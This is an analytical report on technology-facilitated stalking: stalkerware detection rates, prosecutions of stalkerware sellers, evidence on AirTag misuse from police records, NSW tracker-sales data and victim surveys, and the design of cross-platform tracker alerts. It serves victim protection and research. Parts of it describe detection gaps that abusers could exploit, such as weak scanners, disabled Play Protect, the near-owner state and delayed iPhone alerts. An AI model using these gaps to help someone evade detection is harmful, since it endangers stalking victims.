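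Malwarebytes found all 17 stalkerware apps in the test, and Bitdefender, ESET, Kaspersky and McAfee each missed one. The lowest scores were 59% for Trend Micro and 53% for Google Play Protect, the scanner that comes with most Android phones. A target who has never thought about stalkerware is therefore likely to have one of the weakest scanners. EFF suggests that Play Protect scores poorly partly because it is so common that some sellers tell buyers how to switch it off.

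A product that detects stalkerware well one year may not do so later. In AV-Comparatives' 2021 test, G Data was the only product that detected all the stalkerware tested, while the next best found between 80% and 85%. In 2025 the leading group had improved, but G Data found only 65%. Jadhav and colleagues checked their samples against an average of 61 antivirus engines, and on average only 29% of the engines flagged a given sample. That is much worse than the AV-Comparatives results, probably because AV-Comparatives chose popular apps and well-known phone products.

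A warning also has to be useful to someone in danger. Most of the 13 products displayed a general message such as "Threat detected", without explaining that somebody might be reading the user's texts. Most recommended removing the app at once, although removal destroys evidence and can alert the abuser, who may respond with violence. Only Kaspersky's product warned about this. All the products showed their alerts on the phone itself, where an abuser monitoring the screen might see them first.

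AV-Comparatives tested only apps that it and EFF considered stalkerware, so a score of 100% doesn't measure whether a product detects dual-use apps or access through a shared account. A clean scan can mislead a target into thinking that her ex-husband isn't finding her through her phone, when he is doing so by signing in to her account.

### Cases against sellers

In 2014 Hammad Akbar, who sold a phone-monitoring app called StealthGenie, pleaded guilty in a US federal court to selling and advertising it and paid a $500,000 fine. Kaspersky called the fine a record and noted that it ended the app's development. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, settled with another developer, Retina-X, on terms that allowed future sales if the company changed its products.

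The FTC went further in 2021, when it banned Support King, the company behind the SpyFone app, and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. It also ordered them to delete the data they had collected and to notify the owners of the monitored phones. In December 2025 the FTC refused Zuckerman's request to lift the ban. The ban has survived a change of administration, which makes such bans a more credible threat to other American sellers. But it applies only to the people and company it names, and there is no public count of how many SpyFone customers found another app.

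The pcTattletale case moved much more slowly. Its founder, Bryan Fleming, sold the software openly from the United States and advertised it with phrases such as "catch a cheater". Federal investigators opened their inquiry in June 2021, but the product ran for about three more years. It exposed victims' screenshots online in 2021, and according to Malwarebytes' *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* (2026), researchers found it leaking again in 2024. One of them exploited a flaw to take over the website, Amazon locked the company's cloud account, and Fleming abandoned the business. He pleaded guilty in January 2026, and in April the court sentenced him to time served and a $5,000 fine, a hundredth of what Akbar had paid.

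pcTattletale closed because of its bad security and its cloud provider's actions, well before the prosecution ended. AV-Comparatives notes that data breaches have forced other sellers out of business too. Such breaches stop sellers only after exposing victims' private data.

Malwarebytes called Fleming's case only the second federal stalkerware prosecution in a decade. Many of his competitors hide behind foreign shell companies. Fleming also made prosecution easier by advertising to suspicious spouses. A seller who markets the same functions as child protection can much more easily argue that the product is legal. Prosecuting the most brazen sellers therefore gives the others a reason to change their advertising, but not necessarily their products.

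### Less open supply, the same substitutes

Some evidence suggests that the open market shrank. AV-Comparatives tested 20 stalkerware products in 2020 and 2021 and 17 in 2025, after finding that several brands were the same software. For AV-Comparatives' *Stalkerware Detection Test 2025*, EFF's Eva Galperin said that the number of sellers had noticeably decreased. She suggested that US enforcement might have made the market less attractive and that abusers might have switched to cheap Bluetooth trackers. EFF presented both explanations as speculation.

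But Kaspersky detected 182 different stalkerware apps in 2022 and 195 in 2023, and it found 33 previously unseen families in 2024 and 2025. The same product can appear under new names, so these counts don't rule out consolidation, but they do show that people are still developing and repackaging the software. Two convictions in twelve years also seem a weak deterrent for a trade this spread out, and a seller outside the United States has less to fear from either the FTC or federal prosecutors.

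Family-tracking apps, phone finders and shared accounts can all substitute for stalkerware. They remain legal, cheap and useful to millions of people, and most enforcement has left them alone. Nobody has measured how many abusers switched to them when a stalkerware seller closed. The evidence that abusers switched consists of practitioners' impressions and surveys that cannot follow the same people over time. Most plausibly, abusers switched methods, but some may have stopped monitoring once it took more effort.

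Counts of products sold for spying are therefore a poor measure of spying. After a crackdown they will probably fall faster than spying does, partly because sellers relabel their products and partly because ordinary software can do the same job. An AI service advertised as a way to track an ex would be in roughly the same position as pcTattletale. A general-purpose AI agent that can search for anybody is closer to a phone finder, a type of product that the measures of the last twelve years have barely affected.

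## AirTags and the evidence on whether stalking rose, 2021 to 2024

Apple (2021) brought cheap Bluetooth trackers to a mass market in April 2021, when it began selling the AirTag at $29, or $99 for four. Eva Galperin thought some stalkerware users had moved to such trackers. Within a year, women across the United States were calling the police about AirTags in their cars, and Fortune (2022) described the tag as "a product du jour for men stalking women". The police reports leave little doubt that some men used AirTags this way, but they are much weaker evidence on whether stalking became more common. Most of the victim surveys that could show whether it did either ended before the AirTag went on sale or changed their questions afterwards.

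### What the AirTag made cheaper

A single AirTag cost slightly more than Amazon's best-selling GPS tracker of 2020, but the GPS tracker also required a subscription. Four weeks of tracking cost $29 with the AirTag, or 4 cents an hour, and about $45 with the GPS tracker. A full year cost $29 with the AirTag and about $263 with the GPS tracker.

The AirTag's battery life probably mattered more than its price. Apple designed it to run for over a year on a replaceable coin battery, while a GPS tracker's rechargeable battery generally lasts up to several weeks, according to the NSW Crime Commission. A man who tracks his ex-wife's car by GPS therefore has to keep returning to it, and she or a neighbour might see him each time, whereas with an AirTag he may need to go only once.

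The tag was also about the size of a half-dollar coin, while many battery-powered GPS trackers are magnetic boxes meant for the underside of a car. A tag fits in a handbag or a coat, so stalkers can also use it to track someone who doesn't drive. Apple's finding network had nearly a billion devices on the first day because people already carried the phones.

AirTags also have drawbacks for a stalker, who needs an Apple device and an Apple account and faces a higher risk of being caught. An iPhone that detects an unknown AirTag travelling with its user can warn that user, and the alert leads to the tag's serial number and the last four digits of its owner's phone number.

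### What Apple said about misuse

Apple's announcement presented the AirTag as a way to find keys and bags, but also promised "proactive features that discourage unwanted tracking, an industry first". iPhones would notify their users of an unknown tag, and a tag separated from its owner for an extended period would make a sound when somebody moved it. The sound was the only automatic protection for people without an iPhone, and at first it started only after three days of separation.

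In VICE's *Police Records Show Women Are Being Stalked With Apple AirTags*, Galperin called this "a completely ridiculous way to launch a new device". Her main complaint was that Apple had overlooked people who didn't own its products. In June 2021 Apple cut the three-day delay to between 8 and 24 hours. In December it released an Android app that could detect AirTags, but people had to hear about it and install it themselves. In February 2022 it announced louder sounds, more help in locating an unknown tag, and a setup message warning that tracking people without their consent is a crime. Automatic alerts on both iPhones and Android phones came later, after Apple and Google agreed on a shared specification.

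### Motherboard's police records

Motherboard, VICE's technology site, published the first attempt at a count in April 2022. Its reporters asked dozens of the largest US police departments for records mentioning AirTags from a recent eight-month period. Eight departments supplied records, which contained 150 reports in total.

In 50 of the 150 reports, a woman had called the police because her phone kept notifying her of an AirTag that wasn't hers. Half of these women could name a man they strongly suspected, such as an ex-partner, a husband or a boss. Fewer than half of the reports concerned thefts or robberies, for example of a bag or a bicycle with its owner's tag attached. Only one report involved a man who suspected an ex-girlfriend of tracking him.

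Schneier, in *AirTags Are Used for Stalking Far More than Previously Reported*, called this the "first vaguely scientific survey" of the problem, which is fair because earlier reports were anecdotes. But 50 women across eight large departments in eight months is less than one per department per month. The count also can't be scaled up to a national figure, because the eight departments were only the ones that answered.

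The figure of 50 is too high because some callers never found a tag, and some said they had heard about the danger on the news. Police in Dearborn, Michigan, noticed an increase in such calls and thought that at least some came from people whose phones had picked up a tag that happened to be nearby. But the figure is also far too low in other respects, because Android users got no automatic alert at the time and most victims of stalking don't call the police.

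The women's accounts to the police are more useful than the number of calls. One said her ex had slashed her tyres and left an AirTag in the car. Another had a protective order against a man who was harassing her by phone, and he called and threatened her while an officer was in the room. Several had noticed an ex turning up wherever they went, and later they or a mechanic found the tag. Many of these men were already stalking or harassing the woman, and the AirTag was one more tool. A few reports look different. One ex-boyfriend admitted leaving a tag in a woman's car to see whether she was "cheating", and some of the women were still living with or married to the man.

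Motherboard asked the eight departments only about AirTags, so its data can't show whether AirTags added to the problem. That would require knowing how many women reported GPS trackers to the same departments before and after April 2021.

### Why a tool with an alert produces more reports

The number of police reports depends on how many people are tracked, how many of them find out, and how many of those go to the police. AirTags made people much more likely to find out. Suppose 100 men track their ex-partners with GPS devices, and five of the women find the device and report it. If the men all switch to AirTags, and 40 of the women get an alert and report it, the police receive eight times as many reports even though the number of women tracked hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, but when a larger share of victims find out, police reports overstate any increase in tracking.

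Galperin made this argument to VICE, where she read the reports as a sign that Apple's protections were "finally working". She added that an alert gives a woman solid evidence for the police, which stalking victims often lack. An alert may therefore also raise the share of women who report what they find.

Police reports of stalking can rise while stalking falls, even without a new device. The Office on Violence Against Women reported that 22.7% of Americans who were stalked only through technology told the police in 2019, up from 15.9% in 2016. The number of such victims fell by 15% in that time, but by these estimates the number who went to the police rose by about a fifth, from about 209,000 to about 254,000. Reports can grow by an even larger percentage when few victims report to begin with. In an Australian study that the NSW Crime Commission cites, more than 90% of people who had experienced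 abuse through technology had not reported it to the police, so if three more people in every hundred came forward, reports would rise by about a third or more.

### Who bought GPS trackers in New South Wales

The NSW Crime Commission began Project Hakea because gangs were using trackers to plan murders and kidnappings, but it also found a great deal of domestic abuse. It used its legal powers to compel 20 retailers to hand over about a year of sales records, starting in January 2023. The records covered 5,663 GPS trackers sold in 4,176 transactions. About three quarters of the devices (4,287) were magnetic and battery-powered, 1,222 were designed to be wired into a vehicle, and the Commission couldn't classify the rest. It did not collect sales of Bluetooth tags, so the figures don't cover AirTag buyers.

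The Commission identified 3,248 customers and found 3,147 of them in the state police database. It then looked up their records back to 2010.

| Customers among the 3,147 checked | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any relevant adverse record | 1,156 | 37% |
| Person of interest in a domestic violence event | 770 | 24% |
| Linked to serious or organised crime | 472 | 15% |
| Charged with a domestic violence offence | 291 | 9% |
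| Under a violence order at the time of purchase | 126 | 4% |
| Became subject to a violence order after purchase | 90 | 3% |

The Commission rounds the domestic violence figure to 25%. A "person of interest" is someone police regarded as the likely offender when they attended an incident or took a report of it, which is a much lower standard than that for a charge. A violence order, formally an Apprehended Violence Order, is a court order that protects a named person from the defendant.

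The Commission does not compare its figure of one in four with the rate in the general population. The police database is very broad, since it also lists witnesses and victims, and 97% of the identified customers were in it. People who buy vehicle trackers are probably more likely than the average resident to be men and to drive. If 10% of comparable people in New South Wales had a domestic violence record, tracker buyers would be about two and a half times as likely to have one, but only about 1.25 times as likely if the figure were 20%.

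The choice of retailers also raises the figure. The Commission deliberately chose sellers that criminals were known to use or would find attractive, and left out firms that specialise in tracking fleets of company vehicles. Within its sample, nearly 40% of the customers of private investigators and "spy stores" had police records of domestic violence or organised crime, compared with 31% of all customers. The share is probably below 31% among everyone who buys a GPS tracker in the state.

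False names have the opposite effect. In 194 transactions the customer gave no name, a partial name or an invented one, and people with something to hide were presumably more likely to do this.

Comparisons among the buyers don't depend on figures for the general population, and they are harder to explain away. Of the 100 customers who bought the most trackers, 41% had a domestic violence record, compared with about 25% of all customers, and they were twice as likely to have been under a violence order. Some of the 126 people under an order at the time of purchase bought the tracker within days of a court forbidding them to contact the victim. There seem to be few innocent reasons for that timing, though a tradesman under an order might also want to protect his van from theft. The Commission accepts that some of the 391 customers it referred to the police as high-risk probably had genuine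 reasons for buying.

Nearly two years or more after the AirTag's launch, people under violence orders were still buying GPS trackers, which don't alert the target, so tags had evidently not replaced GPS trackers. Nobody has similar records for 2019 or 2020, so the sales data can't show whether such purchases were rising or falling.

### What the charges show

The Commission also reviewed criminal charges under the state's Surveillance Devices Act, which bans the use of trackers, cameras and listening devices without consent. From 2010 to 2023 the police charged 96 people, 90 of them male, with unlawfully using a tracking device. Of these, 79 were charged in domestic violence cases and 14 in organised crime cases. The number of people charged over AirTags after April 2021 was also 14.

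GPS devices still outnumbered tags in these cases over the whole period. The total of 97 cases counts one man twice because he faced charges on two separate occasions. Magnetic GPS trackers were involved in 31 cases, hardwired GPS trackers in 14, Bluetooth tags in 16, and other devices such as phones or tablets in 5. The police had not recorded the type of device in the other 31, but most of the descriptions fit a magnetic GPS tracker.

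Charges under the Act rose from 34 in 2021 to 84 in 2023, and the Commission concluded that the AirTag "almost certainly contributed" to the rise. A breakdown of the charges by type suggests that its contribution was small.

| Year | Tracking charges | Other surveillance charges | Tracking as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8 | 22 | 27% |
| 2017 | 6 | 22 | 21% |
| 2018 | 14 | 16 | 47% |
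| 2019 | 12 | 31 | 28% |
| 2020 | 18 | 16 | 53% |
| 2021 | 13 | 21 | 38% |
| 2022 | 22 | 30 | 42% |
| 2023 | 27 | 57 | 32% |

The other charges mostly concern secret recordings and hidden cameras, which have nothing to do with AirTags. Between 2020 and 2023 they rose from 16 to 57, while tracking charges rose from 18 to 27. Tracking charges therefore fell from about half of the total to a third, but they should have grown faster than the rest if AirTags had been the main cause of the increase. Something else must have raised charges of both kinds, perhaps greater police attention to technology in domestic violence cases. Tracking charges had also been rising before 2021, from 8 in 2016 to 18 in 2020.

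Tracking charges rose faster than the number of people charged. Police charged 17 people with tracking offences in both 2022 and 2023, while charges rose from 22 to 27. From 2010 to 2021, the other 62 or so offenders faced 81 charges, or 1.3 each. At that ratio, the 18 charges in 2020, the last full year before AirTags, would mean about 14 people. That would be an increase of about three people by 2023, in a state of over eight million.

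The same rough method gives a hint about whether AirTags replaced other trackers. Police charged about 44 people with tracking offences from 2021 to 2023. Subtracting the 14 AirTag cases leaves about ten a year who used something else, compared with about eleven a year from 2018 to 2020. That number barely changed, so AirTag offenders could have been an addition. But the other surveillance charges rose by 71% between the same two periods, and if the police had simply become keener, they should have charged more GPS users as well. They didn't, so some GPS users may have switched to tags, though with so few cases it could also be chance.

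Charges are a poor measure of tracking. In 2022 and 2023 the Commission found 21 domestic violence cases in which a man had used a tracker and the police charged him with stalking or intimidation, but not with the tracking offence. If the police began to add that charge in such cases, the number of tracking charges would rise even if tracking did not. Prosecutors also needed the Attorney General's consent for every charge under the Act. In June 2024 the state parliament voted to drop this requirement for tracking charges in domestic violence cases, so an increase after that date may only mean that charging became easier.

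### What the national surveys can compare

Victim surveys avoid most of these problems. The best American series has two comparable rounds, in 2016 and 2019. The table shows both, with the 2016 figures taken from the Office on Violence Against Women's report to Congress. Each figure covers the 12 months before the interview.

| | 2016 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stalking victims | 3,789,000 | 3,420,000 | −10% |
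| Stalked with technology | 3,086,000 | 2,738,000 | −11% |
| Tracked with a device or app | 284,000 | 394,000 | +39% |
| Followed or watched in person | 1,451,000 | 1,344,000 | −7% |
| Stalker waited at home, work or elsewhere | 901,000 | 718,000 | −20% |

In the 2019 survey, 14.4% of people stalked with technology, which includes repeated unwanted calls or texts, were tracked electronically. Hanson and Finklea state this correctly, but people often quote the figure as a share of all stalking victims. Among all stalking victims, the share was 11.5%, up from 7.5% in 2016. Those tracked electronically made up 0.15% of US residents aged 16 or over, or about one person in 660.

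The increase in tracking is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 9,000 to 212,000 more people. By the same test, the fall in stalkers who waited for their victims is significant, but the fall in following or watching is not. These tests treat the two rounds as independent samples, and picking out two behaviours from a list of twelve makes it easier to find a pattern by chance.

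Still, fewer people were stalked, fewer stalkers waited outside a home or workplace, and more of them used electronic tracking, which is what we would expect if stalkers were switching methods. The survey does not follow individual stalkers, so it can't show that those who stopped waiting outside were the ones who started tracking. But it does show that tracking could grow by more than a third while stalking as a whole declined.

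All of this happened before the AirTag went on sale. If the number of people tracked had kept growing at the same rate, it would have reached about 550,000 by 2022 even without AirTags. A later figure would have to be well above that before anyone could attribute the difference to tags. The Bureau of Justice Statistics has not published a later figure.

The CDC surveyed 15,609 adults between September 2023 and September 2024, after AirTags launched, with a response rate of 16.5%. But the results can't be compared with those of earlier rounds. The headline figure also covers stalking over a person's lifetime, including cases from decades ago, so a real increase over three years would hardly change it.

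The most useful survey series spanning the AirTag launch covers England and Wales. ONS estimates that 4% of women and 2.3% of men there were victims of stalking in the year to March 2024, when AirTags had been on sale for nearly three years. The trend is roughly flat, which is evidence against a large rise in the number of victims, but the survey doesn't show whether those victims had trackers in their cars.

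More recent British figures do show an increase. According to ONS, stalking by partners and relatives rose significantly between the year to March 2025 and the year to March 2026, as did emotional abuse, economic abuse and threats. AirTags can't explain a rise in economic abuse, and by then they had been on sale for about four years, so the cause was probably broader than trackers. The series can't be extended back to before AirTags launched, because ONS introduced new domestic abuse questions and warns that the results are not comparable with earlier estimates.

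Australia has no better evidence on whether stalking rose. The two surveys of domestic violence workers by Woodlock and colleagues date from 2015 and 2020, before the AirTag was released.

### The case for new entrants

Albert Fox Cahn, director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a US privacy group, argued in VICE that Apple had made tracking "cheaper and easier than ever" and that its marketing had introduced the idea to abusers who would never otherwise have come across it. Mary Beth Becker-Lauth of the American charity Women's Advocates said that, until fairly recently, the women who came to her programme because somebody was tracking them had an abuser who worked in IT or was very good with technology. If that was generally true, a device that anybody could set up in a minute would make tracking possible for many more men.

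The argument from skill and price is weaker than it sounds. Robert Sullivan, the Colorado man who tracked his wife by GPS in 2000, was a factory maintenance worker. Most of the fall in price and required skill had also happened before Apple entered the market.

Cahn's point about awareness holds up better. Before 2021, a jealous husband had to think of buying a tracker, search for one and pay for a subscription. After 2021, he might already have had an AirTag on his keys. He could use it on his wife at no extra cost and without thinking of himself as someone who buys spying equipment. The man who wanted to know whether his ex was cheating could be such a case, as could others whose partners never got an alert.

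New entrants would also be hard to find in the available records. Police are most likely to catch men they already know, and three quarters of the people charged with tracking offences in New South Wales had faced other charges. A man with no record who tracks his girlfriend for a month and then stops would probably not appear in any records. The Commission describes a man who tracked his wife for about a month in 2016, using a GPS device from a car parts shop, and then killed her. The police had no record of domestic violence by either of them. Any new entrants among the buyers in Project Hakea are probably in the 63% with no adverse record, and nobody knows what those people did with their trackers.

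### The case for method substitution

The evidence for substitution is more direct. The Commission reviewed cases in which men who were already monitoring a woman began using trackers after other methods stopped working, for example when she disabled an app on her phone. In another case, a woman had moved house with the help of a domestic violence service, and her ex-partner kept contacting her to find out where she lived. He then stopped contacting her, and she found a GPS tracker on her car.

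Of the 79 domestic violence offenders charged over trackers in New South Wales, three quarters started tracking after a separation, and nearly two thirds of those did so within three months. Separation is when a man stops knowing day to day where his partner is. More than a third of the 79 were already under a court order protecting the woman they tracked. Many of the suspects in Motherboard's records also had a history of harassment or violence.

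Together with the surveys, this makes it more likely that most people who misused AirTags were already stalking or controlling somebody than that AirTags led most of them to start. In the United States, tracking rose while stalking fell, and in the British survey stalking stayed flat through the first three years of AirTags. Neither result rules out a modest number of people who started stalking because of AirTags. The charge data from New South Wales add very little evidence either way.

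Part of the effect may not show up in victim counts. Police found that a man in New South Wales had checked a GPS tracker on his ex-partner's car more than 500 times in seven days, an average of about once every 20 minutes. Another woman found and removed more than 15 trackers from her car in two years. Cheaper and longer-lasting trackers make constant monitoring easier, and such monitoring could have increased a great deal since 2021 without changing the number of victims.

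A new American survey would help, but its total might not reveal a rise even if AirTags had led to 200,000 additional victims a year. The 2019 estimate of total victims has a standard error of about 120,000. If the new estimate were equally precise, the total would have to change by about 330,000, or a tenth, for the difference to be statistically significant. For the question about tracking, a change of roughly 120,000 would be enough. If tracking jumped and waiting outside homes and workplaces fell to match, that would suggest stalkers had switched methods. Otherwise, the jump would suggest that more people had started stalking or that stalkers were monitoring their victims more closely.

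That test depends on the questions staying the same. The Bureau of Justice Statistics has been trying out changes to its stalking questions to measure online crime better. If it rewords the question on tracking devices, for example to separate tags from phone apps, the answers will be much more informative about the future but much harder to compare with those from 2019.

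## How the cross-platform tracker alert works, 2023 to 2026

When Apple launched the AirTag in 2021, only iPhones warned their users about an unknown tag. In May 2024 Apple and Google closed much of that gap with a shared unwanted-tracking alert for iPhones and Android phones. It can detect a tracker from any manufacturer that follows the specification the two companies wrote, but it can't detect most GPS trackers because their makers still don't follow it.

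### From iPhones to both kinds of phone

According to *AirGuard* (Heinrich, Bittner and Hollick, 2022), Tracker Detect, the Android app that Apple released in December 2021, looked for tags only when the user started a scan. Someone who suspected nothing had no reason to start one. A user who did find a tag had to wait ten minutes before making it play a sound, although the tag could have played one immediately.

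Heinrich and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt began developing their own Android app, AirGuard, in the month the AirTag went on sale. They released it in August 2021, four months before Apple's Android app. AirGuard scanned in the background and sent warnings automatically, but Android limited it to one scan every 15 minutes. By early 2022 it had about 120,000 active users, but most of Android's billions of users had never heard of it.

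Other makers, such as Tile and Samsung, had their own trackers and protections. As a result, people who wanted to protect themselves had to know about the threat, download several apps and keep checking, according to IETF's *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)*. This is the charter of the tracker group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet.

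Apple and Google published a joint draft specification for the alert in May 2023, and the tracker makers Samsung, Tile, Chipolo, eufy and Pebblebee expressed support. In a comment reprinted by iClarified, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, called for "a universal, OS-level solution", meaning one built into the phone's operating system. Apple and Google planned to have a working version by the end of 2023 but released it in May 2024, just over three years after the AirTag's launch. It was included in iOS 17.5 and worked on phones running Android 6.0 or later. Android 6.0 dates from 2015, so the alert reached most old phones as well as new ones. Users didn't have to install an app.

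### What the tag broadcasts

A phone can detect a tag only if the tag broadcasts a signal. *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules, which Apple and Google staff last revised in June 2026. A conforming tag sends a short Bluetooth message at least every four seconds, and preferably every two. The message contains a random-looking address that serves as the tag's temporary identifier, a code that marks the sender as a location tracker, a number for the finding network it uses, and one bit that gives the tag's state.

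A tag is in the near-owner state when it is close to its owner's phone or was until recently. After more than 30 minutes away from that phone, it switches to the separated state, and it must switch back within 30 minutes of the owner's return. The alert software on other people's phones ignores tags in the near-owner state, because otherwise a bus passenger could get an alert about the keys in the next passenger's pocket. A tag must keep broadcasting for 24 hours after its owner could last see its location, so a tracker that reports only occasionally remains detectable between reports.

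The near-owner rule works badly for people who live with their stalker. In one of the composite cases of Delano and colleagues, a jealous partner puts a tag in the target's car. The tag spends most of its time near the partner's phone and triggers no alert while it is there. The target eventually gets an alert but can't find the tag. The partner controls the family's money and would find out if the target took the car to a mechanic.

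### How the phone picks out a tag that follows its user

The specification defines how a tag must behave, but phone makers decide when a tag counts as following someone. Apple doesn't publish its method. Heinrich and colleagues worked out much of it from the system logs and program code of iOS 15.2, released in December 2021, so the details may well have changed since.

That version first set aside the user's own tags, which an iPhone can recognise because it can calculate the identifiers they will use. It stored sightings of other tags along with the phone's location and whether the user was walking or driving. Every two to five minutes, it checked the tags it had seen recently and, by default, marked as suspicious any that had travelled with the user for more than ten minutes and 840 metres. A separate check looked for tags present at two places the user had visited one after the other.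 AirGuard's simpler test required at least three sightings over at least 30 minutes and 400 metres.

After iOS marked a tag as suspicious, it alerted the user promptly only if the user had come home and the tag was still there. Otherwise it delayed the alert, sometimes for hours, possibly to reduce false alarms. Heinrich and colleagues objected that by the time the target gets home, the stalker has the address. That is a serious problem for someone who has moved to get away from an ex-partner. Apple announced in early 2022 that it would address the delay. But after Android phones had gained the alert, an article published by USENIX, a computing association, still described iPhone alerts as usually arriving at home or at work.

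Before showing the alert, the phone requests product information from the tag's finding network. The network's server returns the product's name, a picture and instructions for switching the tag off. It can also return a setting for whether the phone should show the alert at all. Ledvina and colleagues do not explain when a network should use this setting, so the company behind a tracker has some control over whether the person being tracked gets a warning.

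### What the target can do after an alert

The target can use the phone to make the tag play a sound. This works only when the tag is in the separated state, so strangers can't set off a tag on keys that their owner is carrying. The sound lasts 5 to 30 seconds and must reach 60 phons, roughly the loudness of conversation, at 25 centimetres in open air. In a car, seat cushions can muffle it. Delano and colleagues suggest letting targets turn the volume up, and ask for lights and vibration for people who can't hear the sound.

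A conforming tag must also be able to make a noise without a phone, to protect people who don't have a smartphone. If it has a motion detector, which Ledvina and colleagues recommend but do not require, it starts checking for movement after a random period of 8 to 24 hours in the separated state. It then sounds in a short burst when somebody moves it and stays quiet for the next six hours. The first sound comes much later than a phone alert would, so somebody without a smartphone could travel with a tag for most of a day before hearing anything.

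Once the target has found the tag, she can tap it with her phone or press a button on it to open a web page run by the finding network. The page shows an identifier, usually the serial number, and either the last four digits of the owner's phone number or an email address with most letters hidden. A woman who has left her husband will probably recognise his number, while a stranger who picks up lost keys learns little about their owner.

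Delano and colleagues would show no more than the last two digits. By chance, two digits match one number in a hundred and four match one in ten thousand. Two digits would often be enough for a target who suspects one particular man, but they would be much weaker evidence than four to take to the police.

The network keeps fuller details and should give them to the police on a valid request. It should keep them for at least 25 days after the owner unlinks the tag from his account, then delete them. A target who waits two months before going to the police could therefore find that the record has been deleted.

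To stop the tracking, the target has to find the tag and remove its battery or press a button on it. Delano and colleagues want the standards group to consider remote switch-off, but only if nobody could misuse it to disable other people's tags or interfere with the finding network. They also want the phone to display a warning that destroying a tag, like removing stalkerware, can destroy evidence and provoke the stalker.

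### Why the tag's identifier has to change

If a tag always broadcast the same identifier, anyone with a Bluetooth receiver could track the person carrying it. A chain of shops could record each time a customer's keys came through the door. Tags therefore change their identifiers. But the target's phone needs to detect the same identifier repeatedly to recognise that one tag has been travelling with her. If the identifier changed every 15 minutes, a single tag would look like 96 different tags over a day.

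Under Apple and Google's compromise, how often a tag changes its identifier depends on whether it is near its owner. Near the owner, it changes every 15 minutes, though Delano and colleagues give 15 to 30 minutes as the typical interval. Once separated, the tag keeps the same identifier for 24 hours, which gives the target's phone up to a day to detect the repetition.

The compromise protects owners who keep their phone with them, but *Abuse-Resistant Location Tracking* (Eldridge, Beck and colleagues, 2024) found that many people routinely carry separated AirTags. One reason is that families share things, and AirTags can't easily be linked to several people's phones. If a woman takes the car her husband has tagged for his own convenience, a stranger with receivers along her route could follow it all day. Slow identifier changes can also make it easier to follow a target by the tag on her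 own keys.

### Identifiers that last 60 seconds

Eldridge and colleagues showed that tags can change identifiers much faster without becoming undetectable. They first posted their method in September 2023, before Apple and Google released the alert. They noticed that a stalker's target and a stranger with a receiver want the same information, but the target's phone stays near the tag for a long time, while the stranger usually picks up only scattered messages as people pass.

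Their method uses secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of them reveals it and any smaller number reveals nothing. For example, the number 7 can be hidden in a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, with each piece being one point on the line. The point (2, 13) on its own is useless, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. A second point, (5, 22), fixes the line and reveals the 7. With curves of a higher degree, the number of pieces needed can be 20 or 40.

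In the proposed system, the tag picks a new secret identifier every hour. Every 60 seconds it changes its broadcast identifier and attaches a new piece of the secret. Someone who receives the tag's broadcasts for five minutes gets too few pieces to recover the secret, or even to tell that the messages came from the same tag. A phone that travels with the tag for the whole hour collects enough pieces to reconstruct the secret and identify the tag. Phones in the finding network must not share the pieces they receive, because the company running the network could combine them.

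| | Identifier lasts | Messages with the same identifier | Needed to link a tag's messages | Time for target's phone to detect tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules, near owner | 15 minutes | 450 | Two sightings within 15 minutes | No alert |
| Current rules, separated | 24 hours | 43,200 | Two sightings on the same day | 15 to 60 minutes (estimate) |
| Secret sharing | 60 seconds | 15 | More than about 41 minutes of listening | 60 minutes |
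| Secret sharing, fastest version | 4 seconds | 1 | More than about 39 minutes of listening | 60 minutes |

A phone on a train receives pieces from many tags at once, without labels showing which pieces belong together, because labels would also help the stranger. The pieces are like a scatter of points from several lines, and the phone has to find every line that passes through enough of them. Eldridge and colleagues treated the stray points as errors in an error-correcting code, the kind of mathematics that lets a scratched CD play, and developed a decoding method that can recover several secrets from the mixture. It took about two seconds on a Raspberry Pi 3 B, a small, cheap computer, and a tenth of a second on a modern laptop.

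They proved that the pieces can't be linked below the threshold, but they rely on tests to show that the decoding works reliably. Delano and colleagues point out that the scheme needs two Bluetooth messages instead of the current one, because the pieces don't fit in a single message. They also want further work on how well it handles several tags at once. Detection takes an hour, no faster than the slow end of the estimate for Apple's current system. The main benefit for the target is therefore more privacy for any tag she owns, which other tag owners also gain.

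Ledvina and colleagues still use the 24-hour identifier in their June 2026 version. Changing it would require updates to the tags and both phone systems, and the companies may judge that strangers with Bluetooth receivers are less dangerous than former partners who use AirTags. That would be a reasonable judgement, but the 24-hour identifier has not been necessary since 2023.

### Early warnings and false alarms

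The phone also has to balance warning the target early against alarming people who aren't being tracked. A tag that has been nearby for half an hour might be in the lining of her coat, but it might also be on a suitcase in the next row of the train or on keys a friend left in her car. If a tag's owner turns off Bluetooth on his phone, his tag can enter the separated state while he is carrying it, and the person sitting beside him may get an alert. Delano and colleagues see no straightforward fix for this using Bluetooth alone.

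Hidden tags are rare, so even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that about one American in 660 was tracked electronically in a year. If each case lasted a month on average, about one in 8,000 people would be carrying a tracker on any given day, or roughly 125 in a million. Suppose the trackers are all conforming tags and 20,000 of the million also spend part of the day near a stranger's separated tag. A quick rule might give false alarms to 5% of those 20,000, or 1,000 people, and a slow one to 0.5%, or 100 people. All the numbers except the Bureau's are invented.

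| | Alert after 30 minutes | Alert after 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Targets warned, out of 125 | 120 | 110 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 11% | 52% |

Under the quick rule, nine out of ten alerts are false, and people may learn to dismiss them. Under the slow rule, about half are real, but ten more targets get no warning that day and the other 110 get theirs two and a half hours later, when many will already have driven home. A woman who has fled an abusive partner would probably accept a false alarm every week to get the earlier warning, but someone who takes a crowded train every day and has no reason to worry would not.

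In practice, alarm rates may be higher than in this example. *Please Unstalk Me* (2024), a study of AirGuard's users, reports about 1,400 alarms a day across more than 200,000 active installations, or about 7,000 a day per million. AirGuard's users are presumably more likely than most people to be stalked. But even if they were ten times as likely, and every stalked user got an alarm every day, fewer than a fifth of the alarms would be for actual stalking.

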